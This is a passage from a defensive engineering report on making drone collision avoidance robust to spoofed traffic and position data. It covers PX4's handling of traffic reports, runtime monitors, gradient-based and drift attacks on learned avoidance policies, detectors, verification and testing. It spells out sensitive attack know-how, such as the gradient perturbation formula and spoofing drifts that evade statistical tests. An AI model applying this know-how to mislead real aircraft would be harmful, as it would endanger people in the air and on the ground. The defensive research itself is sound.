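Discarding a track that fails a check makes sense only when the track is too far away to matter, and even then the drone gains little beyond a shorter list of tracks. If the drone does discard a track, it should keep testing new reports from the same address.

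### Verdicts that flicker

Suppose the measured distance differs from the reported one by about 340 metres, right at the limit, and random errors give each check an even chance of failing. With one check per second, the result changes about 30 times in a minute. If the drone starts to turn at each failure and cancels the turn at each pass, it may go back and forth for the whole minute without gaining much separation. Other aircraft and the supervisor also cannot tell what it is about to do. Sagetech Avionics' prototype behaved similarly, with blinking warnings and rapid switching between tracking modes.

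Hysteresis prevents this by making a verdict harder to reverse than to reach. The software might fail a position when the difference reaches 340 metres and restore it only when the difference falls below 250. Or it might require five passes in a row. With an even chance of passing each check, five in a row take 62 seconds on average, so a position that failed once would typically stay failed for the rest of the encounter.

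In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to end an automatic recovery. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a clear path ahead. Latching prevents repeated switching between normal control and recovery, but a single false report can then keep a drone off its route for longer. For traffic avoidance, it makes sense to start a gentle manoeuvre quickly and end it slowly, and to reserve long latches for stronger evidence of danger.

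### What 30 airline pilots did

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) exposed 30 airline pilots to false collision alerts in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew for about 30 minutes at 12,000 feet while a simulated attacker tried to trigger 10 alerts. The pilots could leave TCAS on full alerting, set it to show traffic without giving instructions, or turn it off by putting it on standby.

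All but one of the 30 pilots followed every resolution advisory while full alerting was on. But 26 eventually reduced the alerting, after 4.5 advisories on average, and 11 of those ended the flight with TCAS off. Most of the pilots stayed on their route. Six made extra avoidance manoeuvres, such as climbing above the planned altitude, and two returned to the departure airport. Three of the four who kept full alerting suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to ignore them. The fourth did not know that the simulator allowed a lower setting.

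Pilots recognised the false alerts partly because the intruders moved strangely and air traffic control could not see them. Some pilots also said they normally get at most one advisory a year, so several in half an hour were suspicious in themselves. Software could use all of this evidence, for example by querying a ground service to check whether anyone else sees the intruder, and by treating a sudden run of alerts as a sign of interference.

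How the pilots acted on this knowledge is harder to copy. They had no checklist for false TCAS alerts, which one pilot described as "crying wolf", and their responses varied widely. Turning the system down stopped the false advisories, but it would also have stopped a real one. The software equivalent, switching off traffic avoidance after several ghosts, would give an attacker an easy way to hide real traffic. The software should instead lower its trust in the suspicious tracks and leave avoidance on for everything else.

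Each pilot in the study flew without a second crew member, on generic controls, and knew that the research concerned cyber attacks. These conditions may have changed how soon the pilots became suspicious. Eight said the set-up limited them heavily, but all 30 said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft. Smith and colleagues do not report testing whether pilots who had turned TCAS down would have missed a real intruder.

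### How PX4 treats incoming reports

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones. *Detect and Avoid*, part of its current documentation, describes software that receives traffic reports, rejects invalid or outdated ones, and filters out the drone's own broadcasts. It describes no independent check of the reported position, so a correctly formatted report of a nonexistent aircraft would enter the same calculation as a report of a real one.

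PX4 offers two ways to judge a conflict, and the more detailed one uses four alert levels. The highest level applies when an aircraft comes within 153 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically, and the next when it comes within 610 metres horizontally and 76 metres vertically. The other two extend these zones according to both aircraft's speeds. At each level, the drone can warn the operator, hold its position, return, land, or activate its flight termination failsafe. By default it only warns. At a closing speed of 180 knots, two aircraft 610 metres apart would meet in less than seven seconds, so an operator who relied on the 610-metre alert would have very little time to respond.

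With stronger settings, an unverified broadcast can trigger a more drastic response. If an operator assigns termination to the highest level, a single ghost reported 100 metres away could end the flight. PX4 also does not calculate an avoidance path or check whether holding, returning or landing will take the drone out of the helicopter's way.

Several of PX4's rules for real traffic have side effects when some of the traffic is false:

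- The drone requests a new action only when the highest alert level rises. If a ghost has already raised the alert, a real aircraft at the same level triggers no further action.
- The drone does not resume its mission when a conflict clears. This prevents flickering, but one brief ghost could interrupt a delivery.
- The list of active conflicts has five places. When it is full, PX4 removes or ignores the less urgent ones, so a group of nearby ghosts could push a real aircraft off the list.

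PX4 also has a failsafe for losing traffic data, described in PX4's *ADS-B/FLARM/UTM Receivers*. It triggers when the receiver has sent no regular status signal for three seconds, and can then warn the operator or make the aircraft return or land. The failsafe is off by default. It checks only that a receiver is present, so a working receiver that passes on false positions would not trigger it.

An engineer could add position checks between the receiver and PX4. But the documentation describes no field for how much to trust a position, so the added software could only forward or drop each report, like the strict filter described earlier. To widen a doubtful track's uncertainty or respond to the track more gently, the engineer would also have to change the avoidance software.

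### A simple monitor that can take over

It is hard to prove that a complex controller will respond safely to every combination of tracks, and runtime assurance reduces the need to do so. A simple monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to a trusted backup before the complex controller can cause an accident. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch that transfers control.

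The US Air Force's F-16 has a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The drone's manoeuvre takes 33 seconds, during which a helicopter closing at 180 knots covers about 3.1 kilometres. The monitor must therefore act while the helicopter is still farther away than that, even if the complex controller seems to have the situation under control.

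Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Its designers put avoiding harm ahead of preventing collisions, so it does not manoeuvre if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a conscious pilot on board, but a drone that turned off traffic avoidance whenever its traffic data looked doubtful would have no protection when it might need it most.

Other safeguards protect only against a controller's own errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined collision avoidance networks with lookup tables that store the correct advisory for each input a network gets wrong. In their best designs, the networks handled at least 97% of the cases and the tables corrected the rest. The combination gives the correct advisory for every point on the grid of inputs they checked, but if the input describes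 an aircraft that doesn't exist, it still gives the advisory for avoiding that aircraft.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studied monitors whose measurements may be false. The work concerns mobile phone networks, but the reasoning applies more widely. If two sensors measure the same thing and either may be false, a disagreement does not show which one is correct. With three sensors, of which at most one is false, the two correct ones agree. In general, withstanding q false sensors takes 2q + 1 sensors that measure the same thing. If trusted sensors can supply the answer by themselves, the number of false sensors among the others does not matter.

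The monitor may not need the helicopter's exact position either, because the decision to switch depends only on whether an aircraft could be within 3.1 kilometres. A measured distance can establish that, even though it gives little information about direction, provided the reply came from an ordinary transponder.

When the measurements fit more than one state, Al-Eryani recommends that the monitor account for all of them. In one simulated attack, a monitor that used only the state the attacker wanted it to accept never switched to the backup, and the system left its safe range at the 16th step. A monitor that considered every state that fit the data switched at the 13th step and kept the system safe. These results assume measurements without random noise. With noise, the monitor can fail whenever it wrongly rules out the true state. An attacker can still trigger the backup on purpose, so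 the drone must be able to use it often without creating a new danger.

A backup can be simple if it only has to avoid terrain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aircraft able to land vertically can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle. Neither is necessarily safe when a helicopter may be nearby at an unknown position. For the delivery drone, a better backup may be to descend towards a landing site that its operator surveyed in advance, along a path that helicopters are unlikely to use. The drone would need a terrain map, enough battery, and a way to find its position if GNSS interference caused the problem. The descent should not rely on any traffic position that the checks have rejected.

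The backup has to work in difficult conditions, because that is when the monitor will activate it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 failures that remained after a monitor was added to a self-driving system. In all 30, the backup had taken over but could not prevent the failure, and 21 involved dense traffic. Better detection would probably have helped only where it let the backup take over sooner.

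The drone also has to start its backup landing early. Descending from 120 metres at 4 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and a helicopter closing at 180 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. If the drone first detects the helicopter 3 nautical miles away, it has at most 30 seconds to build a track, check it and begin the descent.

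## Protecting a learned controller from false data that passes the checks

Validation can only limit false positions to an acceptance region, so the controller has to respond safely to any report in that region. With the 340-metre tolerance used for active interrogation, a report can pass when the helicopter is three nautical miles away and almost two kilometres to one side of its reported position. Even with the more precise ground radar, about half of the positions that were 259 metres off to the side would pass.

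A test for the drone has to cover errors of hundreds of metres that last for the whole encounter. Researchers often test neural networks against much smaller deliberate errors. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, changed each pixel of a video-game image by at most 0.3% of its brightness range, which could still make a game-playing network choose a different move.

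For each report, the engineer has to consider every actual situation consistent with it. A reported helicopter may be at the reported position, may be at any other position for which the report would have passed the checks, or may not exist. Ideally, the controller chooses a manoeuvre that is safe in all of these cases.

### How a false position changes the controller's choice

Suppose a controller gives a left turn a score of 10 + 0.01x and a right turn a score of 10 − 0.01x, where x is how far the helicopter is to the right of the drone's path, in metres. If the helicopter is 200 metres to the right, the scores are 12 and 8, and the drone turns left, away from it. If a false report places the helicopter 340 metres to the left of its true position, the controller uses x = −140. The scores are then 8.6 and 11.4, and the drone turns right, towards the real helicopter.

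Real controllers have more inputs. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, studied one that receives 36 numbers, six for the drone itself and six for each of up to five other aircraft. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V(s) of a situation s, meaning how well the flight will go from there. The gradient of V gives the change in value per unit of each input. An attacker who knows the gradient can construct an adversarial perturbation directly:

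s′ = s − κ × sign(∇V(s)).

Each input moves by the largest permitted amount κ in the direction that lowers the value. The effects add up, so 36 changes that each lower the value by 0.1 lower it by 3.6 in total. The formula treats V as linear near s. For a smooth critic, the upper bound on the formula's error grows with the square of the permitted changes, so the formula is less reliable across a region hundreds of metres wide.

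The formula finds the false situation that the critic rates worst, which usually looks more dangerous than the real one. Responding to it may cause needless braking and new conflicts, but an attacker who wants a collision would often do better to make a dangerous situation look safe. A test that uses only this formula could therefore miss the more harmful attack.

### When a displacement cannot change the choice

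A simple guarantee holds if the controller's scores change slowly enough with position. Let Q(s, a) be the score of action a, and suppose that no score changes by more than L per metre. If a is the best action at the true position s, b is any other action, and the reported position s′ is d metres from s, then

Q(s′, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − Ld and Q(s′, b) ≤ Q(s, b) + Ld.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

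Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, b) ≥ Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) − 2Ld.

So a displacement d cannot change the choice while the gap between the two best actions exceeds 2Ld. In the example, the gap is 4 and L is 0.01, so no displacement below 4/0.02 = 200 metres can change the choice, but the tolerance is 340 metres. Ruling out a change would require a gap above 6.8 for a displacement of 340 metres, and above 39.4 for a sideways error of 1.97 kilometres.

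The drone has no access to the true position, but the same argument works from the reported one. If the gap at the reported position exceeds 2Ld, the action with the highest score there also has the highest score at every position within d metres. Software can check this in flight and treat a smaller gap as a reason for caution.

If two actions score almost the same at the true position, confusing them loses few points, so a small gap is not always dangerous. A false position can make the controller choose b over a only if their true gap is at most 2Ld, so one wrong decision can lose at most that much, which is 6.8 points at 340 metres. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, this loss could correspond to an extra collision risk of up to 6.8 percentage points. But losses can accumulate when the false position persists. Over a 33-second manoeuvre with one decision per second, the limit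 adds up to 224 points, more than the penalty for a collision, so it no longer gives a useful guarantee.

The guarantee also requires a true upper limit on L. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) estimated L for two critics by comparing pairs of similar situations from simulated flights. They obtained 0.515 for an ordinary critic and 6.047 for one trained to be robust. They had rescaled the inputs, so these values are not per metre. The robust critic's steeper slope does not by itself make it less safe, because its gaps may be larger too. Sampling can miss the steepest places. About 5% of the ordinary critic's sampled gradients were steeper than 1.097, so 0.515 cannot be an upper limit if both figures use the same scale.

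False velocity data can also change the scores, so the gap must be larger. If each metre per second of velocity error changes a score by at most M, the gap must exceed 2(Ld + Mw), where w is the largest velocity error that the checks let through.

### Attacks on learned avoidance policies

When aircraft cooperate to avoid each other, spoofing one of them can make the whole group less safe. In a 2024 MIT thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, Pieper falsified one aircraft's observations in a simulation where every aircraft used a learned policy. The risk of near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within a set distance of each other, rose at several traffic densities. Pieper then trained the policies against the worst case, which made them more resistant.

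*Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks* (Panda and Guo, 2023) combined gradient attacks with lost data packets. It compared an ordinary deep Q-network, which scores each possible action, with a version designed for safety, and measured conflicts, collisions and fuel use. Testing both together is sensible because each lost report also leaves the controller relying on an older position.

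An attacker can also stay within the limits of a spoofing check. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, tested a learned navigator that steers using a depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. They first measured how fast false GPS data could move the PX4 autopilot's position estimate without PX4 rejecting the data. The estimate drifted by about 0.00035 degrees, or 39 metres, in 35 seconds, which they simplified to one metre per second.

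They then applied a drift of that size to the navigator in a separate simulator. The drone started 100 metres from an obstacle, with its destination 150 metres away. It reached the destination when there was no attack, but the drift made it hit the obstacle, whether the destination was directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to the side. The camera data was correct throughout, but the false position changed how the network responded to it.

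These demonstrations cover individual routes, so they do not give a success rate. Jung and colleagues also did not run the policy and the autopilot's check together. A complete system might behave differently, because the drone's reaction to the attack would change the data that the check receives. The experiment still suggests that the threat model should include the drone's own position, because an error there shifts the calculated position of every other aircraft relative to the drone.

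Even correct positions can mislead a controller. In *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated attacking drone to fly near a delivery drone so that the delivery drone's avoidance system, ACAS Xu, would steer it to a different place. The attacker was where it appeared to be, so it would have passed every check in the previous sections. It succeeded 37% of the time when it could fly at 1.5 times its target's speed, and 94% of the time at 2.5 times.

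The simulation made the attack easier in some ways, because the delivery drone flew at a constant 237 knots in two dimensions and had no limit on how far it could stray from its route. Since false data can pass the checks, the limit on diversions proposed earlier for unvalidated tracks would have to apply to validated ones too.

### Training on false observations

Robust training exposes a policy to false observations in simulation but rewards it for what actually happens. Zongo and colleagues trained delivery drones to avoid each other by changing only their speed, in steps of 2.57 metres per second. The drones get each other's positions from Remote ID, a broadcast similar to ADS-B that small drones use. At each step, with probability R, the simulation replaced the true observation with the worst one given by the gradient formula. Positions could be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis,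 speeds by up to 2 metres per second and headings by up to 5 degrees.

Training started from an ordinary policy and added two penalties. The first discouraged the policy from acting differently on true and false observations. The second discouraged it from moving too far from the original policy when the observations were true. With only the first penalty, the policy had many near collisions even on true observations. It did badly under frequent attacks when trained with only the second.

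Zongo and colleagues compared the policies over 100 simulated episodes at each attack rate, counting a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres. The ordinary policy had almost no near collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and the robust policy had almost none until about 35% were false. At 95%, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust policy had about 5.

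They also derived a limit on how much performance the robust policy can lose, but it is hard to make useful. Let B measure the average difference between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let Q_max be the largest possible size of a score. The expected loss is then at most

γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max √(2B),

where γ = 0.99 is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. At R = 0.35, this is 34.65 × Q_max √(2B). Since scores lie between −Q_max and Q_max, no loss can exceed 2Q_max anyway. The formula therefore says something new only if B is below about 0.0017, meaning that the policy responds almost identically to true and false observations.

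A more practical problem is that the simulation decided separately at each step whether to falsify the observation, while a real spoofer is more likely to move a position steadily in one direction. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not cover this and expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. A smooth drift is also the hardest attack for a tracker to reject, so the drone particularly needs protection against it.

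A controller can also be trained against interference with its actions. In *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024), a second learner acts as an adversary while the policy learns to fly. The trained policy produced more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than other learned methods.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained four policies against an adversary that contributed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each action. A selector switched among these and an ordinary policy. It kept a running estimate of how well each resisted attack, gave more weight to recent results, and occasionally tried the alternatives. Under strong gradient attacks, the average number of conflict-free flights was about 5% higher than with ordinary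 adversarial training.

That gain is small and may be hard to reproduce in flight. The selector learns which policy is best from how an attack changes the critic's values, and calculating that change requires both the true and the false observation. Both are available in simulation, but a drone under attack has only the false one.

The spoofing test in this study was also mild. It shifted the drone's position by 0.04 to 0.06 units, while the protected zone around the drone had a radius of 1.5 units. If that radius represented 150 metres, the false position would be only about 5 metres off.

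The approach of Panda and colleagues handled a change of attack better. They trained a policy on gradually stronger gradient attacks while keeping the critic's prediction errors similar from one stage to the next, then tested it on spoofing that was not used in training. With a constant position error, the policy completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust policies. An ordinary policy did better than several of the robust ones, so training against the wrong attack may be worse than no robust training.

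Completing a mission in this test meant reaching the destination within 500 steps, not avoiding every conflict, so the result mainly shows that the policy could still navigate. A second test is closer to the drone's problem because a gradual error made obstacles seem up to 8 metres further away than they were. Most policies still reached the destination, and the new one needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. But 8 metres is small compared with the acceptance region of a distance check.

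These studies gave their simulated attackers very different knowledge:

| Study | What the attacker knows | Full knowledge of the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Pieper | Nothing about the controller's internals | No |
| Panda and Guo, lost packets | Gradients, which normally come from the network's weights | Probably |
| Jung and colleagues, unrestricted attack | The policy, the drone's position and its depth image | Yes |
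| Jung and colleagues, attack within PX4's limits | Positions of the drone, obstacle and destination | No |
| Bertoin and colleagues | Positions, velocities, destination and latest advisory, after practice against the system | No, but it can learn the system's responses |
| Zongo and colleagues | Gradients of the original policy's critic | Nearly |
| Panda and Guo, policy switching | The policy for gradient attacks; nothing about it for spoofing | Only for gradient attacks |
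| Panda and colleagues | The network's gradients in training; positions in the spoofing tests | Only in training |

Keeping the network secret is weak protection. Panda and Guo point out that ADS-B broadcasts are unencrypted, so an attacker could watch how aircraft respond to traffic and train a copy of the policy. An engineer should therefore test against an attacker who knows the policy, but also against attacks that don't require knowing it, because they may be easier to carry out.

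### Detectors at the controller's input

A detector placed just before the controller can check whether an observation would cause an unexpected manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict the current video-game image from earlier images and actions. They ran the policy on both the predicted and observed images and added up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the total exceeded a threshold, the detector reported an attack and the policy used the predicted image instead.

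Suppose the drone's controller assigns probabilities of 0.8 to flying straight on, 0.1 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right when given the predicted position, but 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 when given the reported position. The absolute differences sum to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2, which is a strong reason to check the report. An ordinary residual test might pass the same report if it was only 80 metres from the prediction. This detector does not flag a large residual that makes no difference to the manoeuvre.

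Lin and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, attacking half of the time steps, and it compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. The method still separated attacked images from clean ones during attacks lasting 200 frames, or about 13 seconds. But the attacker in these tests knew only the policy, not the detector. An attacker who knew both could look for an error that fools the policy while keeping the policy's output close to the prediction.

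The method also relies on the prediction staying accurate when earlier images are false. That was reasonable for tiny pixel changes designed to fool a different network. It is less reasonable for a drifting aircraft track, because the tracker predicts the next false position from the previous false ones. Both inputs then lead to the same wrong manoeuvre.

Feature squeezing, one of the three rival detectors, smooths the input slightly and checks whether the output changes. The equivalent for the drone would be to shift the helicopter's reported position by, say, 50 metres in several directions and check whether the controller still chooses the same action. This works well against finely adjusted errors that only just change the action. It does not detect a position that is wrong by a kilometre if the controller chooses the same action everywhere near that position. Genuine traffic close to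 the boundary between two actions will also fail the test, so a failure is better treated as a warning that the decision is sensitive to small changes in position than as evidence of spoofing.

The other two rival methods are meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. An autoencoder, like the LSTM detector described earlier, compresses and rebuilds the input. The dropout method randomly switches off some of the network's units, repeats the calculation 30 times, and measures how much the outputs vary. Both might catch an impossible combination of positions and speeds, but a false helicopter on an ordinary flight path looks like the training data. An attacker may also be able to make genuine data look abnormal, as the earlier experiments on anomaly detectors showed.

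### Attacks that are statistically undetectable

An attack is statistically undetectable if no test flags it noticeably more often than genuine data. The drift of 5 metres per second in the earlier filter example nearly meets this definition.

The drift produced residuals that rose to 6.7 metres and then faded. Suppose that genuine residuals have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The best possible test, designed by someone who knows the exact drift in advance, gives each residual a weight proportional to the change that the drift should cause. Its power depends on the combined size of those changes:

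√(5.0² + 6.7² + 6.4² + 5.2² + …) ≈ 12.6 metres.

The attack shifts the tested value by only 0.42 standard deviations. If the engineer accepts false alarms in 1% of encounters, the test catches the attack about 2.8% of the time, even though the reported position will be 300 metres wrong after a minute. The drone needs a much lower false alarm rate, so in practice the test would catch the attack even less often.

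A faster attack is easier to detect, but this does not restrict the attacker much here. At 20 metres per second, the position is 300 metres wrong after 15 seconds, the combined size of the changes is four times larger, and the same test catches about 26%.

Adding a detector at the controller's input does not help against false data that passes the checks if the detector uses only the same reports. It may even do worse if it relies on the controller's output, which contains less information than the input. An attacker who invents an aircraft can also make it respond to the drone's manoeuvres as a real pilot would, so that the history of observations and actions looks natural.

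### Verifying the networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables

Formal verification can prove how a network responds to every input in a given range. It is particularly relevant to the networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables. According to Bertoin and colleagues, the tables take up about 5 gigabytes, too much for many small drones. The main inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, left, and right.

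Testing a network at selected points, as Christensen and colleagues did with their grid, does not cover the points in between. A verification program covers them by treating the inputs as ranges. Consider a tiny network in which x is the sideways error in hundreds of metres, and the score of the correct advisory exceeds that of its nearest rival by

m = 3 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Each max term represents one unit of a common type, which outputs zero for negative inputs. The engineer wants to prove that m stays positive for errors of up to 200 metres, so x lies between −2 and 2. Each unit can then output anything from 0 to 2. Bounding the units separately gives only m ≥ 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which doesn't prove that m stays positive.

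The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero and m is at least 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and m is again at least 1, so the property holds for the whole range. If the range grows to 340 metres, the program finds that m = −0.4 at x = 3.4, a specific false position that changes the advisory.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰. Practical programs therefore try to rule out large groups of cases at once, and they work best on small networks and narrow input ranges.

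A proof about the network covers a chosen range of inputs, and that choice is an assumption about the sensors. For example, a proof might show that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 5,000 and 6,000 metres ahead and closing fast, but it applies only to the numbers that reach the network. If the intruder is really somewhere else, the network may behave exactly as proved and still steer the drone into it.

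To cover false data, the engineer has to derive the range from the checks. For a reported distance of three nautical miles, the standard interrogation check allows a difference of 340 metres in distance. The range of possible directions depends on the sensor:

- The ground radar's 259-metre sideways limit corresponds to about 2.7 degrees either way.
- The check with a directional antenna allows 45 degrees either way.
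- A distance measured with an omnidirectional antenna allows every direction.

In the last case, no turn is right for every possible position, so even a perfect network would fail the test. Fixing this requires a better measurement or a manoeuvre that does not depend on direction, such as a descent, which ACAS Xu's turn advisories do not include. The intruder's speed and heading also need ranges of possible values, because they usually come from the same broadcast and a single distance measurement does not check them.

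The engineer needs to prove that the advisory keeps the two aircraft apart wherever in the range the true position lies. This requires a model of how both aircraft will move as well as a model of the network. Requiring the same advisory throughout the range would be too strict, because the advisory has to change somewhere, even in the original table.

### Correcting the input or overriding the action

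Robust training builds protection into the policy, while a filter adds it in flight by changing the policy's inputs or overriding its decisions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares these two kinds of filter on an ordinary learned policy. The tests used simulated delivery drones, with position errors of up to 60 metres along each axis and speed errors of up to 2 metres per second. The false data made other aircraft seem further away and less likely to approach.

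Both filters first estimate the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the data. The input filter passes this situation to the policy, which chooses its own response. The action filter keeps the policy's choice only if a safety measure h does not fall too quickly. For two aircraft approaching head-on at distance r and closing speed c,

h = r² − 100² − αrc,

where α controls how much the closing speed matters. The filter requires the next value of h to be at least 80% of the current one. At 300 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and α = 5 seconds, h is 50,000. If both aircraft hold their speed, it falls to 40,400 one second later, just above the limit of 40,000, so the filter allows it.

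The input filter cut the average number of near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, while the action filter made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei plausibly attribute the action filter's result to its one-second lookahead. The policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and overriding single steps disrupts them. With a large α, the action filter did worse than no filter. However, the action filter was simple and hand-written, and one learned together with the policy might do better.

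The input filter's results varied with the severity of the false data:

| Share of the maximum error applied | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The increase on clean data is only from about 2 to 8 events in 100 episodes, so chance could explain some of it. But an increase is plausible, because a policy whose input shows every aircraft as closer than it is will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause another conflict. If the averages are right, leaving the filter on permanently is better overall only if more than about a fifth of flights receive false data. In most regions it would be better to switch the filter on after a warning or a failed check.

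The filter also needs a good estimate of the largest likely error. The results in the table assume 70% of the maximum. When Zongo and Wei assumed only 10%, the filter gave little protection against moderate or severe errors, and when they assumed 100%, it caused more near collisions on clean data. As written, their correction formula at the 70% setting always subtracts 84 metres from the distance between two aircraft along each axis, even if that distance is less than 84 metres. Two aircraft 10 metres apart along one axis would appear to be 74 metres apart in the opposite direction. A practical version should stop subtracting when the distance reaches zero.

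Scaling this filter up to the 340-metre tolerance without new tests would be unwise. An aircraft 430 metres away would appear 90 metres away, inside the 100-metre limit, and in dense traffic the policy might register several apparent collisions at once. The filter also makes a ghost aircraft seem closer, so the drone reacts to it more strongly.

The two studies used the same simulator and the same 60-metre limit, but with nearly all the data false, the ordinary policy had about 18 near collisions per episode in the training study and 0.67 in the filter study. The comparison is not exact, because the attack in the training study used the critic's gradient, also changed headings, and switched between true and false observations. Still, it suggests that the size of an error is a poor predictor of the harm it does, and that a defence tested against one attack may do much worse against another.

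Robust training works without an alarm and without knowing which report is false. In the experiment by Zongo and colleagues, it also did not noticeably reduce safety on clean data. An engineer can add an input filter to an existing policy and adjust it to the local level of interference or the checks a track has passed. The action filter's advantage over both is that its safety condition does not depend on how the policy behaves. Certification authorities may value that, provided the true situation lies within the assumed error.

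Zongo and Wei expect robust training and input filtering to complement each other, but they did not test the combination. For the delivery drone, a reasonable design would train the policy on errors that last a whole encounter and cover the full range that the actual checks accept. The training should include the filter, so the policy learns to handle the cautious traffic data it will receive in flight.

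If the acceptance region is too large for a single worst-case position to represent it, the filter could pass several candidate positions to the controller and choose the action whose lowest score is highest. In the first example, the helicopter might be 200 metres to the right, where turning left scores 12 and turning right scores 8, or 140 metres to the left, where turning left scores 8.6 and turning right scores 11.4. Descending might score 10 in both cases. Averaging the scores, as ACAS X does across its samples, gives 10.3 for left, 9.7 for right and 10 for descending, so the drone turns left and may fly towards the helicopter. The lowest scores are 8.6 for left, 8 for right and 10 for descending, so a drone that compares these descends.

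## Testing the whole chain and judging whether it is good enough

A policy trained together with its filter still has to work with a real receiver, tracker and autopilot, and testing each part separately can miss faults in how they work together. In the 2025 offset flights, for example, the distance check rejected some false positions that the tracker went on using. A test of the check alone would have counted those cases as successes. The engineer has to test the whole chain, from the incoming message to the drone's flight path.

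### From recordings to flights

The cheapest first test is to replay recorded normal traffic through the checks and count how many genuine tracks they reject. The recordings must include the faults of ordinary equipment. *UAS Surveillance Criticality* (Allen, Arnold and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, examined traffic data from the Fargo and Finley radar sites and found significant loss of ADS-B data, altitude discrepancies and aircraft that shared an identification number. An engineer who removes such cases from the recordings will underestimate the false rejection rate.

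Ideally the drone's own equipment makes the recordings on its normal routes, because a ground receiver's recording contains no interrogation distances or airborne radar data. The engineer should set the thresholds on some days' data and count false rejections on other days, since reports from the same day share many errors. Someone also has to check the rejected tracks, as a few may be false. Normal traffic cannot show whether the checks detect attacks.

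To measure detection, the engineer adds false data to the same recordings. Software shifts a real helicopter's reported position or inserts a ghost aircraft, then logs whether and when the checks respond. The false data should be as consistent as the strongest attacker in the requirement could make it. If that attacker can invent realistic motion, the reported velocity has to match the shifted positions. This stage measures detection rates and delays, but it cannot test what the drone does next, because the recording doesn't change when the drone turns and its distances and directions are wrong after the first manoeuvre.

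At each step, a closed-loop simulation moves both aircraft, generates the broadcasts and sensor readings, applies the attack, and runs the drone's actual software. It then uses the resulting manoeuvre in the next step. The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks across much of the continental US. In these models, one network of linked probabilities generates the starting situation and another generates how it changes over time. Other models cover air ambulance helicopters and gliders, which a delivery drone may well meet.

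A simulation can run millions of encounters, including ones that end in collision, but its results are reliable only if its models are accurate. If the simulated radar misses aircraft at random while the real one misses every aircraft behind a hill, the simulation will underestimate the risk.

Flights test those models. Nobody should transmit false signals, because other aircraft could receive them. Instead, the intruder broadcasts its true position, and software in the drone's receiver adds the offset after the message arrives. The crews watch the true positions on a separate display, keep enough height between the aircraft for a wrong turn to be harmless, and can switch the offset off at any time. Before each flight, the engineer should write down what the simulation predicts, because it is easy to explain a result afterwards. Adding the offset in software bypasses the antenna and radio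 circuits, which need a separate test in a shielded laboratory.

Test flights are too few to prove that a system is safe. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. They used the results to correct their simulations and find performance problems. Airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months in ordinary service, which led to further changes in its traffic alerts and tracker.

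### What to measure

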